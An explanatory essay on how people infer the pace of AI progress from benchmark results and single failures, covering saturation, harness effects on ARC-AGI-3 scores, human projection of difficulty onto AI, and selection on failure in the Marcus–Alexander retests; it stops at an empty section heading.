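# How people judge the pace of AI progress from the tasks AI systems pass and fail

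## What it means to judge the pace of AI progress from tasks

The pace of AI progress is the speed at which AI systems become able to do things that earlier systems could not. It can't be measured directly, so researchers, economists and newspaper readers all infer it from much the same evidence, which is the record of tasks that each system solved or failed compared with the records of earlier systems. People who agree on those records still disagree about how fast AI is progressing. Steve Newman starts from this puzzle in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. He says everyone knows that AI is improving but nobody knows how quickly, even though every new model comes with a set of test scores.

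### Level and rate

People who argue about the pace of AI progress often confuse the level, which is what AI systems can do at a given date, with the rate, which is how fast that level changes. Results from a single date can show the level but not the rate, just as one photograph of a car beside a milestone shows where the car is but not how fast it is moving.

A list of the tasks an AI system passes and fails records its performance at one point in time, so it can't show the pace of progress by itself. Suppose a system released today solves 13 out of 20 tasks. Progress on these tasks is slow if last year's system solved 12 and quick if it solved 2, but today's list is the same in both cases. To get a rate, an observer needs lists from at least two dates, with the same tasks and test conditions, and a scale for measuring the difference. The choice of scale causes much of the difficulty in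 judging pace.

AI systems can do worse than human experts and still be improving quickly. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 1,320 pieces of professional work from 44 occupations. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that professional graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than a human expert's in just under half of the tasks, but that performance had roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. People can therefore quote the same benchmark to argue that AI is overrated or that it is unstoppable. Margondai and colleagues treat the trend as the finding and set the level aside, noting among other things that the graders agreed only to a limited extent.

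Claims that AI is "speeding up" are about acceleration, which is the change in the rate of progress. Measurements from two dates give only one rate, so a claim about acceleration needs measurements from at least three.

### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

Most of the task lists in this debate come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell gives two examples from mathematics. GSM-8K has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level.

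The score is the number that the scoring rule produces, usually accuracy, which is the fraction of tasks the system solved. Accuracy is easy to understand, but as Mitchell notes, it doesn't measure whether the system would still succeed if somebody reworded the questions.

Some scores are much harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. Under the scoring rule in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, a system's score for each level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the system took, squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%, for a level that it completed, so that 1% does not mean it failed 99 times in 100.

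A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems available at a given date. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one by 2026. A trend in frontier scores therefore compares the best systems from different dates and leaves out the cheaper ones that many people use.

A benchmark also stops measuring progress once it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. CORE-Bench, for instance, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. After that, measured progress on CORE-Bench is close to zero however quickly the systems improve, because no score can exceed 100%. Real improvements may also go undetected on tasks far beyond every current system,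 where all models score near zero. Researchers respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, which is why Newman finds no basis for a long-term trend line.

The last term is the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and budget. A benchmark score measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect a score. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move in a game, and it deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and had the system summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

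Both runs used the same model, so plotting the two numbers on a timeline would show AI ability almost tripling even though the model hadn't changed. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, and there is also a case for the plain harness, since it treats every company's model alike. Either harness works for judging the rate of progress, as long as people use the same one throughout.

### Twenty tasks and three observers

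An invented example shows how far apart honest observers can end up. Three systems, A, B and C, come out a year apart and attempt the same 20 tasks with the same harness. Somebody has ordered the tasks by the time that a skilled person needs for them, from a couple of minutes up to a working day of eight hours. A solves 2 tasks, B solves 6 and C solves 13. For simplicity, suppose that each system solves the quickest tasks and fails the rest, so that C can do everything B can do and B everything A can do. (Real systems are far less orderly.)

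| | System A (first year) | System B (second year) | System C (third year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 20 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| Share solved | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Tasks failed | 18 | 14 | 7 |
| Solved among the 7 tasks that C fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human time for the hardest task solved | 4 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |

The first observer measures the share of tasks solved, which rose by 20 percentage points in the first interval and by 35 in the second. Another gain of 35 points would finish the list. She judges progress to be fast and might add that it is accelerating.

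The second observer cares about what AI still cannot do. When C comes out, he lists the seven tasks it fails and looks up how A and B did on them. Neither solved any, so he reports that nothing has changed. He is right about those seven tasks, but he chose them because C had failed them, so C's score on them had to be zero. If he had made his list two years earlier, when A came out, it would have held the 18 tasks that A failed, and C would have solved 11 of them.

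The third observer asks how long the hardest task each system solved would take a person, and gets 4, 16 and 64 minutes. The figure quadruples every year, or doubles every six months. This is exponential growth, which means growth by a constant factor over equal periods. She sees no acceleration, because the figure grew by the same factor in both years. Her result depends on a single task per system, so one lucky success could change it a lot. Researchers who measure ability in human working time use a more reliable measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

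All three did the arithmetic correctly but counted different things, and the data alone are not enough to determine whose scale is the natural one. Converting the shares into log-odds (the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) would give another reading, in which the two yearly gains are nearly equal, at 1.35 and 1.47.

The three observers disagree about more than words, because their readings lead to different forecasts, at most one of which can be right. Suppose the seven remaining tasks take a skilled person 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 hours, and a fourth system, D, arrives after another year. If the first observer extends her latest gain, she expects D to solve all 20 tasks. The second expects the total to stay at 13. The third expects D to manage tasks of up to 256 minutes, a little over four hours, which would add five of the seven and bring the total to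 18.

### How people usually arrive at an opinion

AI researchers mostly judge progress by plotting the scores of frontier models against release dates, fitting a trend line, and checking whether the newest model lies above or below it. Since single benchmarks saturate, many prefer a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. They then tend to argue about the slope of the line and how much can be concluded from one new point. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd allowed that Anthropic's model Mythos might mark an acceleration. But he noted that it was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute, which nobody could sustain, might explain it.

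Economists start by breaking an occupation into its tasks. They estimate the share of those tasks that a technology could do or speed up, called task exposure, and ask what that share is worth in wages or output. The result is a level, so to estimate a pace they also have to assume how quickly the share will grow, how soon firms will adopt the technology and what adoption will cost. An economist can therefore accept all the researchers' claims about benchmark trends and still expect the economy to change slowly.

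Most other people judge from their own use and from the news. Their own use makes progress look slower than it is. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest a film gets a decent answer now, but they got one last year too. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) that the year's advances were most noticeable in coding agents, systems that write and run software, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. AI therefore seemed to ordinary users to be standing still. The news, on the other hand, exaggerates progress. As Mitchell observes, companies announcing a new system usually pick the benchmarks on which it beats its competitors, and both companies and the media cite benchmark scores when they claim that AI has surpassed humans.

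### Why the question is open in 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's Standard harness. Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. Many news reports compared that 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% and 62.7% as the like-for-like comparison. Comparing these scores with the 0.5% from March assumes that the foundation did not change its harness after that.

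Even the like-for-like jump in scores can overstate the gain in efficiency, because the scoring rule squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions. A system that finished every level with 14 times the human number of actions would score about 0.5%, while one that needed a quarter more actions than the human baseline would score 64%. The second system is about 11 times as efficient, but its score is more than 100 times as high. Actual runs mix finished and unfinished levels, so this example only illustrates the scale. The gain within six months was still very large on any reading. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, but warns that the games are closed and rule-bound in a way that the real world is not.

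In the same month, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that work inside the laboratories looked quite different. He read OpenAI's internal figures as showing that, from January to July, its models could finish research tasks of roughly fifteen minutes unaided 80% of the time, with July much like the period as a whole. He contrasted this with the several hours that benchmark trends would suggest, but granted that the two sets of tasks are not the same. That gap is a difference in level, which is compatible with almost any rate of progress. Naam's evidence about pace is that the task length had not visibly risen by July.

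Newer evidence from a different company points the other way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

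The estimate also doesn't refute Naam, who was looking at another company's research tasks over an earlier period. And 1.9 is a ratio of two rates, so it can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could overstate the real improvement.

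## What one failure shows, and what people infer from it

Most people learn of a single AI failure through a screenshot or an anecdote, such as the chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Before treating it as evidence, somebody has to check that the failure came from the system under discussion and not from an older model or a poorly designed test. It is harder to judge how far one failure should lower expectations of the same system on other tasks. Several experiments suggest that people make this judgement using a rule that works better for judging other people than for judging AI.

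### Checking whose failure it is

Testing an old model is an easy mistake to make, because the free version of a chatbot often runs one. In early February 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, put a series of questions to ChatGPT, as he had done with earlier models since 2020. He asked for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, and the answer left out several states. He concluded that the excitement about human-level AI was an example of the madness of crowds. But he had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Another writer, who paid $20 a month for access to o1, a newer model that works through a problem in steps before answering, repeated the exercise. o1 listed all fifty states and also managed two follow-up requests, for population densities and for the number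 of vowels in each name. (This was not an exact replication. Marcus had asked about vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, and the other writer allowed that some of o1's figures were probably still wrong.)

Marcus was right about GPT-4o, but he mistakenly drew a conclusion about AI in general from a model that was no longer near the frontier. This kind of mistake makes progress look slower than it is. In the invented example of twenty tasks, someone who tests system B in the third year instead of C, believing B to be the best available, finds a gain of 4 tasks over system A when the true gain was 11. Testing the free model every year gives a fair picture of how free models improve, and those are the models most people use. The error comes from comparing last year's frontier model with this year's free one.

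A single run is weak evidence even with the right model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. By the usual 5% standard, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%, because a system that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one run in twenty. Five failures in five runs rule out success rates above about 45%, and ten in ten rule out rates above about 26%. A failure shared publicly is even weaker evidence, because people who see a wrong answer are the most likely to post a screenshot. If twenty people each ask a system the same question once, and it gets that question right nine times in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them sees a wrong answer.

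The wording and format of a task can also affect the result. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on the unevenness of AI performance, assumes that small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a result in ways that are hard to predict. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) measured the effect of format using puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. AI models did considerably worse when the puzzles came as images rather than text. A model that fails on the images may have had trouble reading the picture rather than finding the rule. Scores on the text version can also overstate a model's reasoning ability, since some of the rules that the models gave relied on shortcuts and missed the abstraction the test's designers intended.

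Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a test. If elicitation is poor, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The harness can also cause a failure. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores from the same day were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. Whether the lower score reflects Astra's own failure depends on what one wants to know. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who would use Astra with OpenAI's tools, and the lower score is for someone comparing it with another company's model. Switching harnesses between two measurements also distorts the apparent pace of progress. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness, but 92 points with Astra's other score. A switch in the opposite direction would hide real progress.

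These checks can turn into excuses, because a defender can always propose one more prompt. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system at work has good reason to care about failures with ordinary prompts, since staff will write those prompts. And a failure can be informative even if the next model doesn't repeat it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) discusses an AI model's mistakes in a chess endgame and concedes that a new release might fix them before the paper is in print. It focuses more on the kind of failure, in which the model did not seem to notice and correct its mistakes the way a person often would. The paper argues that, because AI models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, our intuitions about how success or failure carries over from one task to another are very inaccurate.

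### Why an easy failure does so much damage

Suppose a failure has survived all these checks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied what people conclude from it. They hypothesize that people engage in human projection, assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first, which Dreyfuss and Raux call the Ability Model, describes how we judge each other. Each agent has a single level of ability, θ, and each task a single level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Some results are more informative than others. A strong and a weak pupil will both solve nearly all the easy problems, so a correct answer to one of those hardly helps to tell them apart, but a wrong answer does, because the strong pupil almost never gives one. On hard problems,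 a correct answer is more informative because it points to the strong pupil. Most modern exams use the same logic through item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together.

The other part is the projection itself. An observer knows how hard a task is for people (δᴴ) but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI system (δᴬ), and so works with a mixture:

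perceived AI difficulty = λ·δᴴ + (1 − λ)·δᴬ

Here λ is the degree of projection, between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the observer assumes a task is as hard for AI as it is for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from an observer who starts from human difficulty and then receives a noisy impression of AI difficulty. The noisier the impression, the larger λ becomes. Human difficulty is a natural first guess for somebody who knows little about how AI systems work, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error in general. It misleads people where human difficulty is a poor guide to what AI can do.

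### A worked example

If human difficulty predicts AI success, failing an easy task is stronger evidence that a system is weak than failing a hard one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong system succeeds on 98% of the tasks that people find easy and 60% of those they find hard, while a weak system succeeds on 80% and 20%. The weak system fails ten times as often as the strong one on easy tasks (20% against 2%), but only twice as often on hard tasks (80% against 40%). If an observer initially thinks that a new system is equally likely to be strong or weak, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is strong at 2/(2 + 20), or 9%, after it fails an easy task and 40/(40 + 80), or 33%, after it fails a hard one.

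Now suppose that a task's difficulty for humans is unrelated to whether an AI system succeeds at it. The strong system succeeds on 79% of easy and hard tasks alike, and the weak one on 50%, which are the same averages as before if half of the tasks are easy. A failure on either kind of task then lowers the chance that the system is strong to 21/(21 + 50), or 30%.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the system is strong, if human difficulty predicts AI success | The same chance, if it does not |
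|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 30% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 30% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 61% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 61% |

An observer who projects uses the middle column even when the right-hand one is correct. After the system fails an easy task, he lowers his estimate of its chance of success on another random task from 64.5% to about 53%, when 59% would be right, so his reaction is about twice as strong as it should be. He also overreacts when the system succeeds at a hard task, so projection can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which results they see.

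The same calculation can include the earlier checks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the tester used an old model, which fails half the time however strong the new one is. If the task's difficulty for humans has no bearing on the result, a reported failure should then lower the chance that the new system is strong only from 50% to 42%.

### The experiments behind human projection

To test their hypothesis, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty did not predict AI success, and they found them in school mathematics. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school, and measured the difficulty of each as the share of adult test takers who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its version of August 2023, solved 82% of the problems, against 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of them whether people found them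 easy or hard, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. (ChatGPT got each problem only once, so chance decided some of the individual failures, though that matters less for the average over 414.)

The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved a given problem, and 911 others estimated the chance that ChatGPT had. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 points higher, the estimates were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was almost exactly right. But they were wrong about which problems it would fail, giving it around 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. Part of the difference between the slopes may come from a belief that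 machines are better at maths, since the slope was −0.35 among the participants with the highest opinion of other people's maths. The gentler slope for ChatGPT therefore doesn't have to mean that people project only half of human difficulty onto it.

In the next step, 809 participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their estimate for another, hard one. As predicted, an easy failure lowered the estimate more than a hard failure did, but the difference was modest, at about 5 percentage points (a slope of 0.076 over a 68-point gap in difficulty between the easy and hard problems). For successes, the difference was about 13 percentage points (a slope of 0.164 over an 80-point gap). In this experiment, a problem's difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT had solved it than when ChatGPT had failed, although most discussion of projection is about embarrassing failures.

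A second study looked at what people do with more evidence. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI system and saw whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to AI. Participants then chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best policy would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, and giving everything to AI would yield 13.2. Among the 59 participants who were introduced to the system as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% gave it all 20 problems, compared with 15% of the 58 who were introduced to it as a "black box".

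Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to projection. People who think of the system as a sort of person assume that anyone who beats others at high-school maths must also beat them at grade-school maths. The groups were small, though. An earlier sample of 309 people also handed everything to the black box less often than to Morgan, but they didn't choose the best policy more often with the black box. The researchers put this down to participants misjudging which problems people found harder.

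The third experiment took place outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey responds to each question with an answer from a store that staff have checked, and it sometimes picks the answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three helpful answers and then two useless ones. Half of the parents saw understandable mistakes, and the rest saw baffling ones. The parents' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after baffling mistakes than after understandable ones. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes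 chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen baffling ones.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so differences in its quality cannot explain the gap. Later use was also lower, at 1.3% against 3.3%, but those shares represent about 6 and 15 people. The experiment also concerns a slightly different kind of projection, in which people assume that two texts that look alike to them also look alike to the AI system.

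### Other evidence on what people infer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit more broadly. After seeing a model get some questions right or wrong, people decide where else it will succeed, and the paper calls the rule they follow the human generalization function. Using 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, the paper found that people follow this rule consistently enough for a computer to predict it. It also found that more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them when mistakes have serious consequences. A good answer makes people confident about related questions, some of which the model gets wrong.

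Participants in that study predicted other people's results quite well and AI models' results much worse, according to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). They changed their minds more after a wrong answer from a model than after a right one. But they tended to think that a model's results on simple questions had little bearing on its results on complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that failing an easy task does the most damage everywhere. Both could be true if the damage on hard tasks is real but small, which is consistent with the 5 points in the mathematics experiment.

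An older experiment suggests that people expect AI ability to be similar across topics. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After every 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy on each topic. Without feedback on results, participants estimated that the AI system had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had, compared with 0.8 more for another person.

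Even the two thirds of participants who learned the true scores as they went along expected an AI system's abilities on different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. After the first round with a weak AI partner, they therefore lowered their estimates of its ability on all four topics by similar amounts, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. One bad result can therefore lower people's opinion of a system even on topics where it did not perform badly. However, the AI systems in this experiment date from before 2023, when few people had much experience of chatbots.

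No replication of the mathematics experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. The most direct recent test of the idea went against it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 577 people could use AI to produce diagrams. The researchers introduced errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. Participants used the AI less when they saw more errors, but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, errors on the easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on the hard ones. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, and people who see a run of results can learn the error rate directly instead of guessing it from one striking mistake. Still, anyone who claims that easy failures drive people away from AI has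 to explain this result.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found a related kind of projection. Participants made choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity corrects this tendency. The result supports the general idea that people model AI on themselves, but it doesn't show how they react to failures, because these choices have no right or wrong answers.

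### Whether human difficulty is a good guide to newer models

Projection is more misleading when AI difficulty follows human difficulty less closely. The two were unrelated for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, but that was one old model on one kind of task, and Dreyfuss and Raux present the result as an illustration, not a general claim. Research from the past year has found mixed results.

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how long people took on puzzles they solved with how much text AI models generated while reasoning about the same puzzles. Within a family of puzzles, people and models largely agreed on which were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72, about as high as those between models. Across families, the relationship was negative. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes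 were hardest for the models. Someone who judges what is hard for a model by what is hard for them would therefore do well at guessing which maze a model finds harder, but badly at guessing whether it finds mazes harder than arithmetic.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) shows almost the opposite pattern. It compares AI models that process images and text with children on six kinds of cognitive task. Broadly, the same kinds of task were harder for both children and models, and the match was closer for better models. Within a kind of task, the match was weak. For example, the children were relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. One of the two projects measures effort and the other accuracy, so there is no reason to expect their correlations to match. Together, their results make it unlikely that any single value of λ is right for all tasks.

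*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports poor agreement between how difficult students found test questions and the difficulty implied by AI models' own answers. Even in a subject where the agreement was better than for factual knowledge, with a correlation of 0.386, 32.2% of the questions in the hardest third for students were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Saturation is part of the reason, because when most models solve most of the questions, their results vary too little to correlate strongly with human difficulty. A low correlation on an easy test may therefore reflect strong models and tell us little about whether their remaining weaknesses are strange.

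### From a mistaken level to a mistaken rate

The experiments measured what people believe about a system's performance at one date, not how fast they think AI is improving, so any link between projection and the perceived pace of progress is an inference. It also isn't obvious whether projection would make progress seem faster or slower. Suppose the best systems succeed on 60% of a set of tasks one year and 80% the next. Someone who underestimates both figures by 10 points would put them at 50% and 70%, but would still get the 20-point gain right because the error is the same in both years.

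Projection makes progress look too slow while easy failures last and too fast when they disappear, because the error in the observer's estimate changes from one model to the next. If a new model is much better at hard tasks but still makes one notorious easy mistake, the observer may raise his estimate only from 50% to 55% and conclude that progress has almost stopped. If the new model no longer makes that mistake, he may raise his estimate from 50% to 80% and see a gain of 30 points when the true gain was 20.

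In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux mathematically model how firms adopt a technology as it improves over time. A firm has one task that people find easy and one that they find hard, and AI gradually improves from failing at both to succeeding at both. A firm that judges AI correctly starts using it for one task as soon as it outperforms the staff at that task, and eventually uses it for both. A firm that projects fully never uses AI for only one task, because it believes a single ability governs both, so AI must be either better than the staff at both or worse at both. It therefore goes without AI for some time after using it for one task would have been profitable. When it does adopt AI, it uses it for both tasks, typically while people are still better at one of them.

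In the model, a firm can also go without AI indefinitely, because a firm that never uses AI sees no results that could correct its low opinion of it. Someone judging the pace of AI from such firms would see a long standstill and then perhaps a sudden jump, even though the technology had improved smoothly. This result comes from the model's assumptions, and the experiments did not track any real firm over time.

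Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model, in which a worker divides limited effort among projects done with AI. A worker who underrates the AI spends too much effort on each project, so their joint output grows more slowly as the AI improves than it would if the worker judged the AI correctly. A worker who overrates the AI puts in too little effort, and over some range a better AI can reduce their joint output. In either case, someone who measured progress by joint output would underestimate how much the AI itself had improved. Qi and Wang assume these misjudgements, so experiments would have to show how common they are.

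## How the choice of tasks changes the apparent pace

Even a failure confirmed by every check concerns only one task, so to judge pace, people collect failures into lists and retest them on newer models. The results depend heavily on how they picked the tasks, and the same models can seem to improve quickly on one list and not at all on another. A dispute that began in 2022 between Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander shows how this happens.

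### The dispute between Marcus and Alexander

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of prompts that had defeated GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continued whatever text it was given. According to The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. It also continued a sentence about growing up in Hamburg with a claim to speak fluent English. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been an enormously expensive test of whether a system could learn to think from data alone, that the experiment had so far failed, and that it was time to consider other approaches. After GPT-3 came out later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published new examples of failures, including a GPT-3 story in which someone died after drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it.

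In June 2022, Alexander retested both lists on the latest version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted correct answers to between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and to four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one reader gave it the same 15 prompts and judged all of its answers correct.

Alexander saw a cycle in this. A critic shows that a new system fails at trivial tasks and says that these tasks require true intelligence. A bigger system of the same type then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander argued that the listed failures were no evidence of a permanent limit, since each had disappeared within a year or two, but he stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong about the limits of such systems.

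Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given prompt had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but argued that the kinds of error had not changed. GPT-3 and its successors still made mistakes in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, lost track of people and objects, and produced non sequiturs. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had added the published examples to its secret training data. In Communications of the ACM, he similarly called GPT-4 only quantitatively better than its predecessors. He added that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures without knowing what was in the training data.

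Marcus and Alexander agreed on more than their tone suggests. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined in a second reply on Astral Codex Ten because he expected the same. They disagreed about whether the improvements would continue up to human level. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. That dispute is about where progress will end, whereas the pace so far depends on the quantitative change that both accepted, which neither list measured well.

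### Selection on failure in numbers

Both lists suffer from selection on failure, meaning they were built from tasks that current systems had failed. If luck played any part in those failures, the same model will appear to improve on a second attempt.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. It fails about 50. If someone reruns the unchanged model on only those 50, it solves about 25, so the score on them rises from 0% to about 50%. Rerunning all 100 tasks would still give a score of about 50%, because the model would also fail about 25 of the tasks it solved the first time.

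The illusion is smaller when luck matters less. If the model has a 90% chance on each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance on each of the other 50, it again fails about 50, 5 from the first group and 45 from the second. When it retries those 50, it solves 4.5 from each group on average, or 18% in total.

| Model's chance of success | Failures in first run | Successes on those tasks in second run | Apparent rise from zero |
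|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on all 100 tasks | 50 | 25 | 50 points |
| 90% on 50 tasks, 10% on 50 | 50 | 9 | 18 points |
| 100% on 50 tasks, 0% on 50 | 50 | 0 | none |

If p is the chance of success on a task, the false gain is the average of p(1 − p) over all the tasks, divided by the average of 1 − p. It is at most the model's average success rate on the full set, and equals that rate only when all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Comparing an improvement with that rate is a quick way to check how much of it luck could explain.

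GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had built. If it did about as well on prompts like those on his list, an unchanged GPT-2 retrying the nine failed prompts would have solved at most about two on average, with roughly a 2% chance of solving five or more, so luck doesn't explain Alexander's first result. His second result is much weaker evidence of improvement, because the original GPT-3 passed 45% of Marcus and Davis's tests. On a second attempt at its six failures, the same model might have solved up to 2.7 on average, and could have solved four or more about a quarter of the time.

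The original records show that luck did play a part. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests, with most prompts run at two settings, one that always gives the model's most probable answer and one with some randomness. In one of Alexander's six prompts, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at the first setting and taking the table apart at the second, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Another of the six, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, also had one success and one failure. So the 2020 model had already passed at least two of the six prompts that the 2022 version was supposed to have newly mastered or failed.

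In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran the whole set, without the repeats, on the newer version. It succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts (50%), compared with 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander could not have found such cases, because he had tested only prompts that the older version had failed.

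Marcus and Davis's own comparison doesn't show that progress had stalled, though. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. They also noted that the errors had become subtler and the answers less bizarre, which a count of successes doesn't measure. The set was also skewed, because they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had dropped those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and advised researchers not to use the set to measure progress.

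### The bet on image generation

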